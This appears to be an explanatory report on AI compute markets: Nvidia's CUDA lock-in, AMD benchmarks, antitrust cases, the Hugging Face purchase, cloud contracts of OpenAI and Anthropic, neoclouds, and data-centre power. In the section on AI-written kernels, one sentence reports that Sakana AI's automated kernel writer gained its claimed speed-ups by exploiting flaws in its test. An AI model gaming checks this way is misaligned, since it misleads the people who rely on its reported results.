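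Suppose that Nvidia's chip costs $3 an hour and a rival's costs $2 but does only 80% of the work. An hour of the Nvidia chip's work then costs $2.50 on the rival's chips, a saving of 50 cents. That saves a buyer of 100,000 Nvidia chips about $438 million a year and a buyer of 1,000 about $4.4 million. If porting the software takes 50 engineers who cost $500,000 each, either buyer would spend $25 million, so switching makes sense for the large buyer but not the small one.

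The table keeps these illustrative prices and changes only the rival's throughput.

| Rival's throughput | Cost of the same work, per hour | Yearly saving, 1,000 chips | Yearly saving, 100,000 chips | Chips needed to recover $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $3.33 | −$2.9 million | −$292 million | Never recovered |
| 70% | $2.86 | $1.3 million | $125 million | about 20,000 |
| 80% | $2.50 | $4.4 million | $438 million | about 5,700 |
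| 90% | $2.22 | $6.8 million | $681 million | about 3,700 |
| 100% | $2.00 | $8.8 million | $876 million | about 2,900 |

Below 67% throughput, the cheaper chip saves no money at any scale. Better software is therefore very valuable to AMD, because every gain in throughput increases the saving and makes the chip worthwhile for smaller customers.

By the same arithmetic, the most Nvidia could charge before a buyer left is R/t plus the porting cost spread over the buyer's chip-hours. At 80% throughput, that limit is about $2.53 an hour for the buyer of 100,000 chips and about $5.35 for the buyer of 1,000. Nvidia doesn't charge small customers nearly that much more, partly because they can rent from clouds that buy in bulk. Large buyers can still ask for a discount by threatening to leave, even if they never do.

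Porting costs vary more in practice than in the example. A start-up that runs a popular open model on standard software may have no kernels of its own, and someone else has often done the porting already, so the move might take days. Customers with unusual code and few chips, such as a university group testing a new model design, are the most firmly tied to Nvidia.

The rival chips also have to be available at the assumed price. In May 2025, SemiAnalysis, which published *AMD 2.0*, compared the cost of inference on AMD and Nvidia chips. For customers who bought their chips, AMD's were cheaper for some models, but Nvidia's were cheaper for short-term renters because so few clouds offered AMD chips that their rents stayed high.

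### How strong the tie is now

The illustrative figure of 80% is close to what testers have measured. In *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (2024), SemiAnalysis timed matrix multiplications in a common 16-bit format. The H100 reached about 720 trillion operations a second, or 73% of its advertised peak. AMD's MI300X has a much higher advertised peak but reached only about 620 trillion, which is 47% of that peak and 14% slower than the H100. SemiAnalysis attributed much of the shortfall to software.

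ROCm has improved since that test. AMD added the MI300X to PyTorch's automatic testing, which catches faults before each release. In one set of these tests in April 2025, AMD's chips passed 77% and Nvidia's more than 90% (Patel and colleagues). SemiAnalysis then started InferenceMAX, a public benchmark that reruns its tests every night with current software and plots how many tokens each chip produces against the speed each user sees. In its first results, from October 2025, AMD's newer MI355X was competitive with Nvidia's B200 on cost for some models at some speeds.

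Triton reduces the amount of code that is specific to one supplier's chips. A programmer describes operations on whole blocks of numbers, and the compiler arranges the threads and memory transfers. OpenAI reported in 2021 that a Triton kernel of fewer than 25 lines could match cuBLAS on 16-bit matrix multiplication. However, code that runs on several suppliers' chips is not guaranteed to run fast on all of them. In *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025), IBM researchers began with a generic attention kernel that reached 19.7% of the speed of the best existing one. They raised this to 105.9% by redesigning the kernel and tuning its settings for each chip, while keeping a single code base for Nvidia and AMD.

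Google avoids CUDA. Developers write models in JAX, a Python library, and the XLA compiler generates the TPU code. Google trains Gemini this way, and Apple trained the server model for its 2024 AI features on 8,192 TPUs. Free access to TPUs helped Google win outside developers. Volunteers trained GPT-J, a well-known open model, on TPUs that Google lent them. AMD has since copied the idea with its own developer cloud.

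There is less evidence about training on AMD chips. The start-up Zyphra trained its ZAYA1 model on 1,024 MI300X GPUs in 2025 and reported results comparable to those of several well-regarded small models. This shows that ROCm can support a long training run, but a frontier model needs many times as many chips, and failures that are rare on a thousand chips become routine at that scale.

AI models that write kernels could weaken developers' ties to Nvidia more than any of these. *KernelBench* (Ouyang et al., 2025) gave models 250 tasks, from single operations to complete networks. For each task, the model had to replace ordinary PyTorch code with a version that ran faster and gave the same results on random inputs. The best models of early 2025 succeeded on fewer than 20% of the tasks. By the end of that year, Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reported a system of AI agents that produced correct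 kernels for all 250. It also wrote 160 standard PyTorch operations for three kinds of hardware, including AMD's GPUs and Meta's own chip, and cut development time from weeks to hours.

The two results are not directly comparable, because Meta's 100% measures only correctness. Kernel benchmarks are also easy to cheat. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced large speed-ups from an automated kernel writer, then found that its system had exploited flaws in the test. But porting suits AI unusually well, because the old kernel provides a reference answer for every input and the new kernel's speed is easy to measure. Models have also become much better at programming since these experiments.

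If AI cut the yearly porting cost in the earlier example from $25 million to $2.5 million, the break-even point would fall from 5,700 chips to 570. The buyer of 1,000 chips could then save money by leaving Nvidia too. Little would change for the largest buyers, because their porting costs were already small compared with their savings.

### The move to networks and whole systems

CUDA no longer appears to prevent a rich and determined developer from using other chips. OpenAI and Meta have ordered gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and Anthropic runs Claude on three families of accelerator. Switching is easier still for inference, because a company that serves one model to millions of users depends on a limited set of kernels, so porting and tuning each one is practical.

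Nvidia's revenue nevertheless doubled in a year. Scarce supply explains much of that, since customers who can't get enough chips from anyone will take Nvidia's. But some analysts think customers are now tied to Nvidia by its networking and racks rather than by CUDA. Patel and colleagues observed in 2025 that AMD was comparing its eight-GPU server with Nvidia's, while customers were comparing it with Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. They expected AMD to get its first chance to catch up when it released its own rack, due in the second half of 2026.

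A rack depends on more software than the kernels. NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between chips, has to suit the links and switches, and other programs divide requests between chips, detect failing parts and restart interrupted jobs. Blackwood notes that a large installation creates value only if its operator can keep the entire system working efficiently. A rival that matched every cuBLAS kernel would still have to match the software that keeps the whole system running.

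Nvidia has also begun to sell NVLink, its technology for connecting chips, to companies that design their own. Its NVLink Fusion programme lets custom accelerators connect to NVLink, and Amazon has said that its Trainium4 chip will support it. A customer could then stop using both CUDA and Nvidia's GPUs but still buy Nvidia's networking technology.

The two views are largely compatible. Benchmarks and orders both indicate that CUDA's hold has weakened most for large buyers and for inference. Nvidia's networking and complete racks now probably tie those customers to the company more than its software does. Smaller developers with unusual programs still depend on CUDA, and AI-written kernels are the most likely way for that to change.

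### Competition cases

The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia offers larger allocations of chips to customers who also buy its networking gear and Groq processors, according to a Reuters report relayed in 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. During a shortage, such an offer could be worth more than a discount. A customer who prefers another company's switches might still buy Nvidia's to get its GPUs sooner.

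The department's investigation began under President Biden and also covers Nvidia's acquisitions and its stakes in other companies. The acquisitions include Run:ai, whose software divides GPUs among jobs, and SchedMD, which maintains a scheduling program that many supercomputers use. Officials are also examining a $20 billion deal with the chip start-up Groq, in which Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives without buying the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that officials want to know whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid a merger review. The investigation was still open in mid-November, when Seyfferth (2026) listed it in *Semafor* among three Justice Department proceedings that could affect Nvidia, but it may not lead to a lawsuit.

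France may be the first to rule, and its case is the most likely of all to deal with CUDA directly. Its competition authority raided Nvidia's offices there in September 2023, and the authority's 2024 study of generative AI warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA. In July 2026 the authority's chief investigator said the case was "nearing the end" but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

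The European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai without conditions in December 2024. It reasoned that customers had alternatives to Run:ai's software and that Nvidia was unlikely to make its GPUs incompatible with those alternatives. Commission officials have also asked companies about bundling, but there is little public sign of a formal case against Nvidia.

China's case concerns Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, the source of its InfiniBand networks. The Chinese regulator approved the deal in 2020 on seven conditions, two of them secret. The public ones require Nvidia to supply Chinese customers on fair terms and to keep its products compatible with rivals' hardware. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, and nine months later it made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken both the conditions and Chinese competition law. The regulator has not published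 a final decision. Nvidia says the findings concern its compliance with American export controls, which force it to sell weaker chips in China (Stan (2026), in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval*).

If Nvidia is right about those findings, it cannot fully satisfy both governments, and the case is only partly about competition. Even so, the Mellanox conditions are the most direct attempt by any authority to stop Nvidia from using its network to shut out other chips. Since April 2026 Nvidia has been allowed to ask the regulator to remove them, but they stay in force until the regulator agrees.

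### The Hugging Face purchase

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open AI models, for $12.93 billion. The site has more than 18 million users and over 3 million models. Hugging Face also maintains widely used programs for loading and running those models, including versions for AMD's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The deal would give Nvidia control of software its competitors use to reach developers.

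In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) argues that Nvidia's money, engineers and infrastructure would make Hugging Face more reliable and open models more widely available. Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the site. Huang promises that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to build on it or deploy through it. He says Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, approached him about the sale.

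Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep the site open. More open models lead more companies to run their own AI, and most of them would use Nvidia's GPUs. Driving away rivals' users would reduce the value of what Nvidia is buying. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) nonetheless describes the purchase as a way for Nvidia to increase its control over AI software and development tools.

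The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would let the company "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against competitors, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

Huang's promises rule out the crudest abuse, shutting out other chips. They don't cover smaller advantages, such as which chips a new model supports on its first day, which chip the example code uses, or how quickly engineers fix faults on AMD hardware. CUDA became dominant largely through advantages like these. A regulator could make the promises binding, but it would have to measure the quality and timing of support for rival chips, which is much harder than checking that the support exists.

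## Cloud providers and the developers who rent from them

Most AI developers rent their accelerators from cloud providers, and the largest providers sell competing AI models of their own.

### What a provider sells

To train a frontier model, a developer needs a cluster, a group of accelerators connected closely enough to work on one job. The provider supplies the chips, building, power and network, along with storage for the training data and for checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that engineers save at regular intervals. Engineers need checkpoints because parts often fail in a large cluster. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Automated tools handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant manual intervention.

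Cloud providers also sell developers' models to their own customers. A bank with an Amazon cloud account can add Claude to its existing bill, under security controls it has already approved. Anthropic says more than 100,000 customers use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A developer that leaves a cloud provider could therefore lose customers as well as access to chips.

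Developers rent mainly because it is faster and takes less money upfront. The provider already has land, a grid connection and a place in Nvidia's queue, and it pays for the building years before the rent covers the cost. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt and only $46 million in capital spending in a quarter. In return, the developer pays the provider's profit margin and depends on its construction schedule.

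### Why cloud market shares mislead

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon had 26% of this market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. According to the Synergy figures that Haranas reports, their combined share fell from 62% a year earlier to 61%, even though Google gained three percentage points.

These market shares are a poor guide to who controls large training clusters. They combine rent for accelerators with rent for websites, databases and office systems, which may not use AI chips. They leave out the chips Google uses to train Gemini and everything Meta builds for itself. They also include Anthropic, with 2% of the market, although it rents most of its computing from other companies on the list. Revenue from the same chip may therefore be counted twice, first as rent paid to Amazon and then as Anthropic's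 sales.

Ownership of accelerators is a better measure, and Epoch AI estimates that five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. Ownership still doesn't show who has the right to use the chips, because a developer can reserve a whole site for years without owning any of it.

Signed contracts fill part of this gap. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the announced contracts for AI computing. Oracle and Microsoft are each due to receive about $300 billion and Amazon $248 billion, together 54% of the total. If no other supplier is larger than Amazon, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for sellers is between about 980 and 1,700, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The index for buyers is about 4,000, because OpenAI accounts for 47% of the total and Anthropic for 43%. Some of the sums are upper limits, and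 the total omits chips that companies keep for their own models. Still, the figures suggest that the market for very large clusters is more concentrated among buyers than sellers.

### What makes a provider hard to leave

Regulators have focused most on egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud. Amazon's standard price in its main American regions starts at 9 cents a gigabyte and falls to 5 cents for large volumes. At those rates, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs about $54,000. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up only 2,000 gigabytes, so its developer could move it for about $180. Egress fees therefore hardly matter to a company with a computing bill in the billions. They matter more to a business that wants to split its work between two clouds. Exchanging a petabyte between them every day could cost close to $20 million a year.

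Proprietary services make it even harder for developers to switch cloud providers. An application written around Amazon's databases, access controls and monitoring tools needs rewriting before it can run elsewhere. Custom chips have a similar effect, because a developer that tunes its software for Amazon's Trainium has few other places to run it.

Free credits bring customers in before switching providers becomes expensive. Google, for example, has offered AI start-ups up to $350,000 of free cloud services. By the time the credits run out, the start-up's data and software are in Google's cloud, and moving them would take engineers away from the product.

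For the largest developers, spending commitments matter much more. Suppose a developer has promised to spend $11 billion with one provider this year and has exactly enough work to use it up. A rival cloud offers to do $2 billion of that work for $1.5 billion. Accepting would raise the developer's total bill to $12.5 billion, because it would still owe the first provider $11 billion. So the rival can win only work that exceeds the commitment, however low its price.

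Exclusivity and revenue shares also tie developers to cloud providers. An exclusive provider can stop a developer from renting or selling elsewhere. A revenue share gives the provider part of the developer's sales, sometimes including sales made through other clouds. Both were central to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

Finally, a provider may invest in a developer that then spends much of the money on the provider's services. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $15 billion more in Anthropic, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the companies' commercial agreements. Google has offered up to $20 billion, with conditions that include revenue targets. Zinner (2026) gives these terms in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, drawing on the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. Amazon's $15 billion would cover about 16 months of Anthropic's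 average minimum payments to Amazon, which is far less than the full commitment.

### OpenAI: from one provider to several

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, when it invested $1 billion. In January 2025 it gave up exclusivity over new capacity but kept the right to match other providers' offers. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a company and committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services.

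In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through a cloud. OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud, but Microsoft (2026) says they will still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, but the total is now capped. In exchange for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026).

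OpenAI's head of revenue, Denise Dresser, wrote in an April memo that the company's exclusive partnership with Microsoft limited its reach among business customers, according to the Vietnamese site index.vn. Amazon had already agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon. Amazon also became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents, which is a smaller exclusive right than Microsoft's.

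| OpenAI's supplier | Sum | Capacity | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300 billion | 4.5 gigawatts | about five years from 2027 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | not disclosed | signed October 2025 |
| Amazon | $138 billion | includes about 2 gigawatts of Trainium | signed November 2025, expanded February 2026 |

These three contracts make up 94% of the $730 billion that AIStockWire attributes to OpenAI. OpenAI has no public prospectus, and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so the headline sums may overstate what it must pay. Its spending plans have still grown. It told investors in February 2026 to expect a computing bill of about $600 billion, and a presentation in July put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

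### Anthropic: three clouds and a rival's data centres

Much more is known about Anthropic's contracts, because it had to describe them before selling shares to the public. The sums and dates below come mainly from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which summarises the company's November filing. The SpaceX terms come from Zinner.

| Anthropic's supplier | Sum | Dates | Way out |
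|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | a serious breach, or capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

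If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It also expects to pay Google and other suppliers $125 billion to $150 billion for additional TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031.

The Amazon agreement covers up to five gigawatts, with nearly one gigawatt due by the end of 2026. Microsoft's original contract, from November 2025, allowed for up to one gigawatt. Estimates of Google's TPU capacity vary. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives five gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, while the investment site inter.capital gives about 3.5 gigawatts for 2027 to 2031.

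Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, totaled $900.9 billion in the November 10 filing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). That is slightly more than Anthropic's current revenue, which was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. The company also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. But its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

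Anthropic accepts this risk because running short of capacity is also expensive. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that too little capacity would send customers to competitors. He plans commitments around a pessimistic forecast that growth should exceed about nine times in ten.

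Anthropic has built software that chooses which supplier's chips run each job. This gives the company bargaining power over new purchases, but little over the $276 billion it already owes the three large clouds. In September it also began leasing sites and equipment for a programme named Anthropic Direct. Partners will provide the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them. The leases total $125.2 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The programme should reduce Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies that compete with it, but it adds another long commitment.

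### When the landlord depends on the tenant

Cloud providers also rely on these contracts. The table compares each contract's average annual value with the supplier's annualized cloud revenue from its latest reported quarter.

| Contract | Average yearly value | Supplier's yearly cloud revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with Oracle | $60 billion | $46 billion | 129% |
| Anthropic with Google | $16.5 billion | $123 billion | 13% |
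| Anthropic with Amazon | $11.0 billion | $184 billion | 6% |
| Anthropic with Microsoft | $6.7 billion | $133 billion | 5% |

Oracle is by far the most exposed. It has to build capacity for one customer that is worth more each year than its entire present cloud business. Amazon could lose Anthropic's minimum payments and still have 94% of its current cloud revenue. It is more exposed as an investor. Amazon valued its holdings in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that this is more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon.

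The table understates Microsoft's risk because it omits the company's contract with OpenAI, which has no published schedule. Analysis of Microsoft's filings suggests that OpenAI provides around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Investors react quickly to news about such tenants. On 8 October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had circulated earlier. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up: The Other Side of the Headline*. Most of the gap between the two revenue figures came from different ways of counting sales through cloud providers, so the share falls reflect investors' nervousness more than a weakness in OpenAI's business.

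Cloud providers and developers depend on each other, but their interests still conflict. Google, Microsoft and Amazon need accelerators for their own AI models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs" and may learn enough about its business to improve their own strategies (Forlini). A provider that withheld chips from Anthropic would lose rent and damage its investment in the company. During a shortage, it could still decide that its own model was worth more. Unless the contract fixed delivery dates, Anthropic might struggle to prove that a delay was deliberate.

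### Neoclouds

Neoclouds seem the obvious remedy, since most have no frontier model to favour. CoreWeave, one such provider, began by mining cryptocurrency. At the end of 2025 it was earning more than $1.5 billion a quarter and had become one of the ten largest cloud providers, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Its 2% market share in the third quarter of 2026 implies quarterly revenue of roughly $3.4 billion.

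A neocloud typically signs a long contract with a large customer, borrows against that contract and the GPUs, and uses the loan to buy more GPUs. Lenders want a customer they trust to pay, so neoclouds depend on a few rich customers from the start. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. OpenAI later signed CoreWeave contracts worth up to $22.4 billion.

Nvidia, which supplies and invests in CoreWeave, agreed in September 2025 to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032, in an initial order worth $6.3 billion. The agreement makes CoreWeave a safer borrower and provides Nvidia with customers who don't design competing chips.

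Anthropic has also turned to neoclouds. *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) reports that a draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda. The average annual value of Nscale's contract with Anthropic is about 23 times Nscale's annual revenue (Cape Fear Advisors). Nscale must therefore grow much larger before it can deliver what it has sold.

SpaceX rents Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic, which is unusual because SpaceX also owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the contracts' average yearly value equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue. Either company can end the contracts with 90 days' notice once the fixed periods end in January and March 2027. This makes it easier for Anthropic to leave SpaceX than to leave Google,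 but SpaceX could also take the chips back for Grok within months.

Neoclouds have loosened the hyperscalers' control over who can rent a cluster, and the slight fall in the three largest clouds' combined share is consistent with that. They have done much less for customers who can't offer a large contract. Hyperscalers are among their biggest customers, so part of the new capacity goes to the same companies. Microsoft told investors in October that some GPU capacity it rents from others was arriving late (Sean). Nearly all neoclouds also buy from Nvidia, which leaves the concentration in chip supply unchanged or makes it worse.

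### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres disrupted Snapchat, Signal, the payment service Venmo, the AI search company Perplexity and thousands of other businesses. The fault began with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. Automated programs maintain the address records that let software find the database. One fell behind and replaced a new set of records with an old one. A second program then deleted the old set as out of date, leaving the database with no address.

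Amazon restored the address within three hours, but full recovery took about fifteen. The system that starts new virtual servers also relied on DynamoDB, and its backlog grew so large that engineers had to slow incoming requests before it could catch up. An AI service can therefore fail while all its accelerators are working, because a login system or database it depends on has stopped.

A developer can protect itself against outages by keeping a working copy of its service in another region or with another provider. Spare servers for an ordinary website are fairly cheap, but spare accelerators are scarce and expensive. A training run that occupies a whole cluster also can't simply move to another one. Developers such as Anthropic that have several suppliers can redirect some user requests, but a small company that reaches its model through one cloud marketplace has to wait.

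### What regulators have done

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published its study of AI partnerships in January 2025, after demanding documents on Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's agreements with Anthropic. FTC staff found that the cloud companies had gained shares in the developers' revenue or equity, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to exclude rivals. The agreements also required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds, deprive other developers of computing power and give the cloud companies sensitive information about competitors.

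An FTC study of this kind cannot change a contract. Microsoft replied that its partnership with OpenAI had helped to create one of the world's most successful AI start-ups and had encouraged others to invest. Most of the exclusivity that concerned the FTC has since been removed from the OpenAI agreement, probably because OpenAI needed more capacity and customers than one cloud could provide, but the spending commitments have grown much larger. According to press reports, the FTC opened a broader investigation of Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses in late 2024.

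Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a wider investigation of cloud services in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. It concluded that competition was harmed by egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud), technical barriers, and Microsoft's practice of charging more for some of its software when customers ran it on a rival's cloud. It did not conclude that spending commitments harmed competition, though these are the terms in AI contracts that most strongly tie customers to a provider.

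The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose rules of conduct on them. Amazon said the recommendation ignored clear evidence of competition, and Microsoft said the market had never been so dynamic. In March 2026 the CMA chose a narrower course. It announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software and relied on voluntary steps by both companies to reduce egress fees and make their clouds work better with other providers' clouds.

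The European Commission is considering similar powers under the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. The Act normally identifies gatekeepers by counting users, which works better for social networks than for clouds with a few thousand very large customers. In November 2025 the Commission therefore opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should qualify even though they miss the numerical thresholds, aiming to finish in about twelve months. A third investigation, with a target of eighteen months, concerns whether the Act's rules suit cloud services. Amazon replied that designation could discourage invention and raise costs for European companies, while Microsoft described the European cloud market as highly competitive.

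Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has given customers a right to switch cloud providers. A provider must let a European customer leave with no more than two months' notice and normally complete the move within 30 days. Until January 2027 the provider may charge only what the switch costs it, and after that it may charge nothing. Google responded by letting customers in the EU and Britain move data free of charge between clouds they use in parallel, and Microsoft began offering such transfers at cost.

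These rules should help a European business that wants to move its databases. They would do little for a frontier developer, even a European one, because the Data Act still allows fixed-term contracts with penalties for leaving early. A developer in Anthropic's position could move its model free of charge and still owe the provider tens of billions of dollars.

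## Electricity for data centres

A cloud provider can't earn money from an accelerator until the data centre that houses it has power. Electricity is only about 5% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, but it can take longer to obtain than anything else a site needs.

### From the grid to the chip

Power lines run at hundreds of thousands of volts because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. The heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so ten times the voltage cuts the loss to a hundredth. At the edge of the site, large transformers reduce the voltage to a few tens of thousands of volts, and smaller ones near the computer halls reduce it to a few hundred. If the grid fails, batteries keep the servers running until backup generators start.

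Inside the rack, power supplies convert the alternating current to direct current, typically at about 50 volts. Regulators beside each chip then lower the voltage to below one volt. A chip that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amperes, more than the main supplies of six American houses can carry. Almost all of this electricity turns into heat. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries the heat away, and chillers or fans outside release it.

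The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects that by 2027 a server rack the size of a large refrigerator will have the same peak demand as 65 households. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also reports that a data centre's demand can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. At a one-gigawatt site, that is like switching a 500-megawatt power station on and off.

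### What a gigawatt costs to run

IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, in megawatts. Overhead is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power, and the difference goes mostly to cooling and conversion losses. Utilisation is average demand as a share of the maximum. Together they give a site's yearly consumption:

Energy = IT power × overhead × utilisation × 8,760 hours

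A site with one gigawatt of IT power, an overhead factor of 1.2 and utilisation of 80% uses about 8.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $500 million.

Building and equipping such a site costs roughly $40 billion to $50 billion. If the servers account for $30 billion of that and last five years, they cost $6 billion a year, twelve times as much as the electricity. The Epoch AI estimate that Akimitsu cites puts servers at 60% of the total cost of ownership, which would make the total $10 billion a year and electricity 5% of it.

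Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the total by only 5%. Leaving the servers idle costs far more, because they lose about $500 million of value every month, as much as a year's electricity costs, even before counting lost sales. An owner can reduce this loss by taking delivery of the chips later, but may then lose its place in the queue for them.

### The largest sites

Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, is now the largest AI data centre in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). In September the largest was Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, at 946 megawatts. The table combines Epoch AI's November estimates with its list of the largest planned sites.

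| Site | IT power now, MW | Planned IT power, MW | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 | below 1,531 | not listed |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | below 824 | 2,263 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (OpenAI) | below 824 | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | below 824 | 1,632 | 2028 |

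Epoch AI infers these figures from the number of chips where it can, and otherwise from cooling equipment visible in satellite images. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle could therefore have between 740 and 1,450 megawatts, and the order of the top three is uncertain. At an overhead of 1.2, the finished New Carlisle site would need about 2,300 megawatts at peak, nearly three times the average demand of San Diego.

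Few large AI data centres in the United States are being built in remote places with spare power. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, counts 21 under construction, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

### Why connections take years

The largest AI data centres take less than two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Much of the electrical equipment takes longer to arrive. The table's waits for transformers, turbines and memory come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a former State Department official's summary of the IEA's 2026 report. The figure for transmission lines comes from the IEA's 2025 report, and the one for European hubs comes from the think tank Ember's *Grids for data centres* (2025).

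| Item | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 1 to 2 years |
| Construction of a large AI data centre | under 2 years |
| Large transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years |
| Grid connection for a new American power plant | about 5 years |
| New transmission line in a rich country | 4 to 8 years |
| Grid connection for a data centre in Europe's main hubs | 7 to 10 years |

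Before a utility connects a large customer, its engineers simulate the grid at the hours of highest demand, with a major line or power station out of service. If the new customer would overload another line, the utility has to strengthen that line first. Each study usually assumes that earlier applicants will build what they asked for, so when one withdraws, the engineers may have to repeat later studies.

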